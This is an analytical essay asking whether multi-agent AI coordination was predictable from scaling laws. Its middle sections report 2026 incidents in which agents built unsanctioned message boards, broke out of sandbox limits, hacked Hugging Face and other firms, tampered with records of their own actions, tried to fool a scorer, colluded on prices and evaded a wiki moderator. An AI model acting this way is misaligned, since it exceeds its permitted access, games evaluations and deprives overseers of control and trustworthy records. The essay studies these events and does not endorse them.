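# Could Coordinated Planning Among AI Agents Have Been Predicted from Scaling Trends?

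## What had to be predicted, and what counts as predicting it

In coordinated planning, several AI agents pursue a goal together, exchanging information, dividing the work and adjusting their plans to one another. By 2026 developers were selling products built on it. It had also occurred without anyone arranging it. For example, OpenAI agents worked together to hack the AI platform Hugging Face, communicating through what METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, called an unsanctioned message board.

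Asking whether anyone could have predicted this from the way AI systems were growing combines three questions: whether people expected agents to coordinate at all, whether they expected it by 2026, and whether they expected this much of it. A forecaster can be right on one and badly wrong on another, and it is easy to pass off an answer to the easiest as an answer to all three.

### Agents, scaffolds and a task split three ways

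A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools, to carry out a task. The model reads its instructions and proposes an action, such as a web search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. This loop continues until the agent finishes or gives up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the loop to distinguish agents from other programs that use language models.

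A scaffold is the software around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the tools and the code that connects them to the model, which together let an agent keep notes, make plans and work with less human help. A scaffold can also let a model work with other agents.

Suppose a user wants a report on the semiconductor shortage. One agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns part of it to each of three subagents. The subagents search at the same time and send back their findings, and the orchestrator writes the report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes what happened when the orchestrator's instructions were too short. One subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while the other two duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The remedy was to have the orchestrator give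 each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and tools, and clear boundaries.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system in general terms as a set of agents, a shared environment, a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and an orchestration policy. In a centralised system, messages run through an orchestrator. In a decentralised system, the agents exchange messages as peers. A hybrid system mixes the two. In an independent system, the agents work in isolation and something else combines their outputs.

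### The parts of coordination

Coordinated planning requires several things, and agents can manage some of them without the others. Agents have to find out that other agents exist, communicate with them, divide the work, and settle conflicts. They also need some shared memory, so that one agent's discovery is still available when another needs it. Sometimes an agent also has to give up an individual gain so that the group does better.

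An orchestrator's scaffold gives agents ready-made discovery, communication and memory. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) removed that scaffold. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and access to a simple shared data store, which they described to each agent as its own scratch space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one computation, and no prompt mentioned other agents or sharing. Joint success occurred, and only through the store, so a single piece of shared infrastructure can provide discovery, communication and memory at once. This is a fairly thin kind of coordination, though, because neither agent needs to be aware of a partner, so long as one reads and uses what the other left in the store.

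Copies of the same model have difficulty dividing work because they tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a trial in which 30 agents started building a game together at the same moment. Eighteen of them each opened a separate line of work in the shared code under the same name.

Two agents conflict when they go for the same thing. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) examined 8,511 such conflicts, nearly all of them over goals, and measured how often the agents settled on the same resolution without bargaining. Tacit agreement depended a good deal on the model. Five of the seven models agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time, while the two Llama models did so 70.7% and 60.6% of the time.

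Giving up an individual gain differs from the rest because an agent may know how to do it and still not do it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents held a performance contest and the losers conceded, abandoning the task their own user had set. The agent working in Rust had looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. Yet the same company also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. There, the agents all defected at the same time, even though they could talk to each other.

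Someone who predicted "coordination" without saying which parts they had in mind could be right about the messages and wrong about the sacrifices.

### Assigned and unprompted

Coordination is assigned when a developer or user sets the agents up to work together, as in the semiconductor example. It is unprompted when nobody set them up to do so, or when somebody meant to keep them apart. In Kim and colleagues' terms, a developer who assigns coordination chooses the topology. In the most extreme unprompted case, the developer builds an independent system and the agents turn it into a decentralised one.

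Some results fall between instructed and unprompted coordination. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one could not finish its task without a change that the other controlled, and recorded the favours that bypassed the intended workflow. With all three models, roughly four in five favours followed a request, and the helper volunteered the rest. Nobody had assigned the favours, but the agents could ask for them. Anthropic's pricing game is closer to unprompted coordination. Competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit, began fixing prices almost as soon as they had a private channel. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the sellers still used a public listings board to match prices to the penny.

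The two kinds of coordination call for different forecasts. Assigned coordination depends largely on what developers decide to build, which a forecaster can learn about from products, papers and job advertisements. Unprompted coordination depends on whether someone has left models an opportunity to coordinate, and on what models tend to do when they have one. A correct forecast that companies would sell teams of agents is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster foresaw isolated agents finding each other.

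### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition: a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a propensity as what a system tends to do.

Test designers often model the chance that a system succeeds at a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's capability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, greater capability always raises the chance of success. With a = 1, a system whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one two units above it succeeds about 88% of the time.

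Unlike a capability, a propensity can be too high as well as too low, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The paper models the chance of success by multiplying two curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only while the propensity stays inside a band. In its example, an agent chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, $15, and an agent can fail to choose it by being too cautious or too reckless. In the paper's tests, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

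Readiness to work with other agents plausibly works the same way. An agent with too little of it ignores a useful partner, and one with too much helps when it should have stayed out. If so, we can't tell from a rising capability curve which way the propensity will move. This readiness may not be a single propensity, since Romero and colleagues treat cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate traits and point out that an agent can be high on both, as in team games.

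There is some evidence that capability and propensity are only weakly related. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put models under mounting pressure and counted how often they used a tool that their instructions had warned them against. That rate had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on a popular chatbot leaderboard. The comparison is between different companies' models, not one line of models over time, and it concerns forbidden tools, not teamwork, so it bears on coordination only by analogy. *PropensityBench* also found that giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%. This is perhaps more awkward for forecasters, because no scaling curve takes a tool's name as an input.

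*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) is more directly relevant. In its experiments, some of the more capable models cooperated less than weaker ones, although helping had no downside for them. Some models disregarded the group's results even when explicitly told to cooperate. Tiny incentives changed the behaviour of models that understood the task but did not help.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect different trends for different kinds of coordination. They expect general improvements in communication and reasoning to help with miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. When agents have different goals, or collude when people want them to compete, the problem comes from their incentives, and more capable agents may make it worse.

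Capability still matters, because an agent that cannot use a shared message board will not organise anything on one, however inclined it is to try. A capability trend can therefore support an estimate of the earliest date at which some kind of coordination becomes possible, but how often it then happens is a separate question.

### What a scaling trend is

A scaling trend is a measured regularity that links performance to computing power, model size, quantity of data or release date. The best known are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion. Other trends track change over time. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of software task an agent can complete doubles about every seven months. Over two years, that multiplies the length by 2^(24/7), or nearly 11, and turns a two-hour task into one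 of about 21 hours. This calculation assumes that the trend continues, and it predicts only the length of task an agent can complete. To predict that agents will organise each other, a forecaster has to add an argument about what an agent capable of a 21-hour task would do around other agents. That step is especially uncertain if coordination is an emergent ability, one that smaller models show no sign of. There was also no agreed curve for coordination itself. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which performance followed an S-shaped curve as the number of agents grew, and another that found no universal pattern.

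### Tests for a forecast

To count as a prediction, a forecast should have been written down before the event. Memory is not enough, because people who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. The forecast should also name the behaviour. "Models will become much more capable" was a good prediction, but it is not a prediction that agents will divide up work among themselves.

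A forecast should give a mechanism, because people can be right by accident. Someone who expected agents to coordinate because companies would train them to do so did not foresee agents getting around their isolation. The forecast should also say by what year agents would coordinate, how many would be involved, for how long, and to what effect. A probability shows how confident the author was. Finally, it has to be possible for events to have proved the forecast wrong.

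The usual way to score a probability forecast against a clear outcome is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

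| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Because the score squares the error, forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so it is lowest when q equals p. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 70% every time averages 0.21, while one who said 90% every time averages 0.25, the same as one who said 50% every time.

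A single score is weak evidence, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Selection is a worse problem. Many people write about the future of AI, so anyone who searches their work after the event for the best-fitting sentence will find something impressive. The count should also include the same writers' wrong predictions.

The prediction "agents will coordinate some day" has no probability to put into the formula. It also has no date, so it can never be proved false, and no threshold, so two agents passing a file between them would satisfy it, as would a thousand running a joint attack. An invented forecast supplies all three: "By the end of 2026 an outside investigator will document at least 100 agents, which their developer meant to keep apart, exchanging messages over a channel that nobody gave them. Probability 10%." METR's report, from which the programmer Simon Willison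 quotes a figure of roughly 1,200 agents, would have shown that this forecast came true. The forecaster would have received a poor score, 0.81, but would still have told readers more than the person who wrote "some day".

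## The coordination observed among AI agents in 2026

People most often judge forecasts of coordination against the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board between July 8 and July 13, 2026, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant all 1,200 to work alone.

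### How the agents found each other

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is unintentionally impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

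Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had no tool for messaging the others. But the agents all installed software from the same internal service, which did not keep its users' activity separate, so each agent could see what others had fetched. An agent could also create folders that others could see and use the folder names as messages. On July 8, seven hours after learning that it could create folders, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and made a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

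This happened more than once, so it was not a lucky accident. Other agents had opened a different board on the same service about five hours earlier, and the agent that started the main board did not know about it. Agents had also been leaving each other messages there before July, until OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the messages. Still, only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the main board. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning effort were behind most of the incident. A shared service was enough for some agents to find each other, but a forecaster who expected most of them to do so would have been wrong.

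In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, an agent could use a partner's data without knowing that it had a partner, but the agents on the OpenAI board knew about each other. One reasoned, "We've found other agents!" They also quickly understood abbreviated messages that an outsider could hardly read. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because so many were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Similarity can also hinder coordination, as in Anthropic's game-building trial, where it caused a naming conflict between agents.

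### How they divided the work

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The second agent became the board's most prominent coordinator. In its reasoning, it complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and it sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents, which often passed parts of them on to others.

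Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had dropped to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became busier. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine (30%) had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. An agent that received an assignment didn't necessarily spend its whole run on it.

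Unlike an orchestrator that a developer builds into a product, the coordinator had appointed itself and had no formal authority, and other agents could ignore it. Agents did much of the work without being ordered to. The investigators had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time and label each agent's motives, which could be several. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work. Messages sharing information or ideas also outnumbered explicit coordination messages, such as claims and holds, by about ten to one. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the group was closer to a decentralised system with a few influential members than to a centralised one.

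During the attack, agents often specialised in particular "lanes", and several agents assigned the others to them. OpenAI describes some agents looking for credentials while others concentrated on communication, and agents offering their expertise in return for help. A few made explicit trades. In one, an agent proposed that it and another agent run monitoring programs for each other, and the other agent accepted.

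Agents were also influenced by what others were doing. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread rapidly, more than 90% soon joined. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites such reasoning to argue that the group made individual agents' failures worse. The 90% figure may overstate how uniformly agents joined, because it covers agents that had been on the board for at least four hours and could miss those that read a few messages and left. OpenAI found some that did leave, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical".

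### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents that share files can easily undo each other's work, and these agents developed rules to prevent it. They used a HOLD to ask others to wait or to leave something alone, and a VETO to block a proposal. An "owner" was responsible for a file or project.

In one case these rules worked rather well. A team kept a file in a shared store, and only the file's owner was allowed to write to it. The file disappeared and the owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that another agent in a similar position had waited a while and then acted, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and agreed to hold off writing.

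Another agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. A different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped it. The agents' standards were not high in general, since the first agent would have sent the email from a computer that the agents had hacked.

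Nothing enforced these rules. One agent said it would go ahead with a risky plan unless somebody vetoed it, then waited about 40 seconds. OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another had "ignored our pause requests". It also describes an agent that doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent treated this as authorisation, although any agent could have posted it.

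New conventions spread when agents copied each other. On July 9 one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main message list had become too long. Eight hours after that, a third agent saw one of these mailboxes and copied it. The third agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

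The agents adopted cryptographic signatures last. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

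### Agents that put their own tasks at risk

Some agents also accepted a risk to their own success. They were trying to learn how the scoring program worked, but an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot watch the scoring. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board afterwards. The program could interfere with the scoring and make the agent fail, and the agent would never see the report.

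The coordinator appointed recruiters for experiments like this one and told them to look for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. When one agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours, a recruiter urged it to "please honor commit" because the results would help hundreds of others. The agent seems to have gone through with it, but the investigators are not certain. Another agent got permission for its experiment only by agreeing to "permadeath".

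Some of these experiments ended badly for the volunteers. Early on July 9, an agent that another had urged to volunteer tried to restart its own environment and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

The volunteers often gave up less than it seems. Many had already seen their answers in a way they thought would disqualify them, so they expected to fail whatever they did. One volunteer that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after deciding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first suggested the reporting programs deleted its own program a few minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

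An agent that expects to fail has little to lose by helping, which may partly explain why these agents cooperated when those in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma did not. It can't be the full explanation, because agents also shared discoveries freely when they had nothing to gain. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding (using others' work without contributing), although agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks.

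### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The scoring experiments are the most convincing example, because a lone agent cannot learn what happens after it stops. One volunteer received suggestions or files from at least a dozen others. After it submitted, its program sent back the start of the command that ran the scorer.

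The board also gave the agents a memory that outlasted any one of them. Their environments occasionally restarted, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but messages on the board survived. One agent built a monitor that posted regular signals, so that a gap in the signals would show the others when a restart had happened. Agents also used the board to share software and back up their notes. They broke into the systems of several companies, including OpenAI, and tampered with records of their own actions.

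It is less clear how much of this required a group. Nobody has given a single agent the same total computing budget and compared the results. The investigators say they can't tell how hard some of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

In the days that the investigators studied, the group never achieved its main goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer. The agents had worked out the correct flags within hours, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents didn't need to fool the scorer and could have passed by submitting their flags.

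Hundreds of agents worked for days on a problem that did not exist, and OpenAI says they gained nothing on the test. Communication may have made the mistake harder to correct, because agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags in case it disqualified them. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of how effective the coordination was. A forecast that agents would communicate on a large scale was much more accurate here than a forecast that they would solve problems by communicating.

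### Where coordination broke down

The agents predicted restarts poorly. One told a team to prepare for the next wave on very little evidence, and the wave did not come when predicted. Another wrongly thought it had found a regular interval between restarts and persuaded agents to speed up their plans. Some of the reporting programs raised false alarms when the agents that had installed them touched the wrong file, and those agents had to apologise. Another agent found that somebody had changed shared code despite its HOLD, so a job it had planned would now do the wrong thing.

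The group also lost its leaders on July 12. At about 01:30 UTC, many agents stopped at once, probably because of something outside their control. Investigators used a model to identify the attack's eleven most important coordinators, and all eleven were gone by early that morning. Activity on the board fell sharply. It is hard to know how much of the drop was due to losing the coordinators, because many ordinary participants stopped too and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. A new coordinator was active by July 13, so the group could replace its leaders to some extent.

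### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of their data came from July 7 or later. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

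Their records were fairly complete by the end, with about 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that posted them, and they believe they identified the sender of six more.

How the records were read is a bigger problem than the records themselves. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They worry in particular that its summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". They ran separate scans for joint projects and for team structures, but did not have time to read much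 of the analysis from either.

Their understanding also changed considerably between visits. After the second, they had only about 30% of the relevant activity and were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name, usually that of the main coordinator. They had assumed it was a stage in some collective project. I would trust the counts of agents and messages more than the details of who led whom.

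The conditions were also unusual, because many tasks were impossible and OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards it uses in its public products. In later tests, the public ChatGPT setup made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, but this figure does not cover coordination. OpenAI had also trained models to work together on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. Nobody outside the company can test these explanations on the main model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to research. The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on this scale without anyone arranging it, but it doesn't show how often they would do so on solvable tasks with normal safeguards.

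### Two other message boards

A second case involved a different company's model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, adds, citing AISI's technical report, that agents in separate runs, most of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a GitHub repository as a shared "message board".

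This coordination was on a much smaller scale. AISI identified unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 10 of the 122 runs, and its public account mentions no coordinator or system of vetoes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could reach GitHub without breaking out of anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. Still, agents built on another company's model, in another organisation's test, had left instructions for agents with which they had had no contact.

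The third case began before the Hugging Face attack but became public later. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and Larsen, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki. The agents had web-lookup tasks with several rounds of questions, and their developers had tried to stop them from writing to the internet.

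According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), the agents first managed to write to the wiki on May 24, and large-scale coordination began on June 16. Agents that got a question early sometimes posted the answer, and agents that got the same question later used it. Willison counted about 13,000 edits by the agents in a week. When the agents noticed that a human moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that posters used 3,700 distinct names, but agents chose their own names, so this is not a reliable count of agents.

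The wiki weakens the idea that agents coordinate only when they face impossible hacking tasks, because these agents were looking up information. But there is less evidence about them. The researchers saw only the agents' public posts, not their reasoning, and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They inferred that the agents were OpenAI's partly from the names and internet addresses, and they think this group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters it had been unable to review the findings before publication.

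Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. Outsiders could find it because the wiki was public. They could not have found a message board on a company's internal systems, so the known cases may well be an undercount.

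## Whether smooth scaling curves can predict new abilities

A forecaster who wanted early warning of the 2026 message boards would have started with scaling laws, because developers and investors already used them to plan. Scaling laws predict a model's training loss well, but it is hard to predict any of the model's abilities from that loss.

### What the laws predict

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its overall loss is the average over a very large body of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this average falls as a power law when the model, its training data or the computing power used to train it grows. Some of the trends spanned more than seven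 orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing power (or data, or model size), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are positive numbers fitted to experiments. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C, which is a straight line with slope −α. The exponent is usually small. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the loss above the floor by only about 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much computing power.

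*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a formula for a model's loss, L, that separates the effects of model size and data: L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers use this formula, known as the Chinchilla law, to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data.

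Even the loss becomes harder to predict for models trained with much more computing power. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the computing power. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. A good loss also doesn't guarantee a useful product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws.

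### Why a predictable loss leaves abilities open

The loss is an average over all the text, so any one ability contributes very little to it. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to an addition problem, and a model goes from giving the right digit a probability of 0.1 to giving it a probability of 1. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000023. That change is too small to see on a scaling curve, even though the model has learned to add perfectly.

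*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) said that a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its specific abilities, just as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on individual days. Its clearest example was three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80% of the time. In another example, Google models that wrote programs hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size next doubled.

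Ganguli and colleagues had a second reason for expecting surprises, which matters at least as much for coordination. Models accept any input, so a whole area of competence can go unnoticed until someone supplies the input that brings it out. A shared service where agents can read each other's folder names is one such input. A developer who had only tested agents one at a time would have had no scaling curve for coordination.

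Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave these jumps their usual name, emergent abilities, and argued that nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating from smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples, including some techniques for using models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Agents rely heavily on such reasoning, so testing an agent scaffold on a small model could have made the approach look useless.

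Experts can misread a flat scaling curve. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but was trained at a larger scale, later did better than chance.

### The argument that measurement creates the jumps

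Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters, (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which also rises smoothly. But if a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, the score is that probability raised to the power L. For long answers, the score stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

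The same arithmetic applies to plans. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and each step depends on the one before, so a single failure ruins the plan. If each step works with probability 0.95, the plan works with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 0.99 per step it is 61%, and at 0.999 it is 95%. Someone who tracks only whole plans would see agents go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, while the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 99.9%.

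The calculation changes if a second agent checks the work. In the right-hand column below, the checker catches every failed step and the first agent retries it once, with the same chance of success as before.

| Reliability of each step | 50-step plan succeeds | Succeeds with a checker and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 95% | over 99.9% |

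If each step has a 0.95 chance of success, adding the checker raises the plan's chance of success from 8% to 88% without changing the model. Real checkers would do worse, especially copies of the same model, which may overlook the same mistakes. Real steps are also not independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their own independence assumption is false, although it gives results that resemble the published curves.

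To test the argument, they rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how many tokens were wrong, and the jumps became smooth slopes. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models were above chance. A small test can miss a low success rate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the 50-step plan about once in 200 attempts, so a researcher who ran 100 attempts would have a 60% chance of seeing no success and might conclude that the agent lacked the ability. Finally, they looked at the jumps others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of those jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

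The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities were illusions, not that such abilities are impossible. It also helps forecasters less than its title suggests, because for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. An agent either breaks into a system or fails to, and a group either restores its lost file or loses it. Partial-credit scores can help people anticipate these changes, but their practical effects are still abrupt.

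### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers was already improving while accuracy was still flat, but they could not predict from the loss at what scale accuracy would start to rise.

Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the exam questions, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous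 measure, followed the same pattern. The Brier score, another continuous measure, started falling earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not always a real improvement. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on their data and tokenization, so it can't be applied to another company's model.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions from 12 benchmarks across five families of models. On its main example, a science test, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with computing power for about 90% of questions. This fell to only about 40% once the right answer was compared with the wrong ones on offer.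 A larger model may raise the probability of the right answer from 2% to 6% and that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 8%, and so start getting the question wrong. Similarly, an agent may have to choose between working alone and writing to a stranger. We could forecast perfectly how attractive writing becomes and still not know how often the agent will write, because working alone may become more attractive too.

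Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both sides of the dispute missed the role of chance. Researchers usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead took a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final layers to random values 80 times, and trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most versions scored near zero because they could not answer in the right format. With 10%, the versions split into two groups, one near zero and the other at the level of random guessing or better. Above 20%, all 80 scored around that level or better. A model three times as large showed no such split at 10%. The two groups also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

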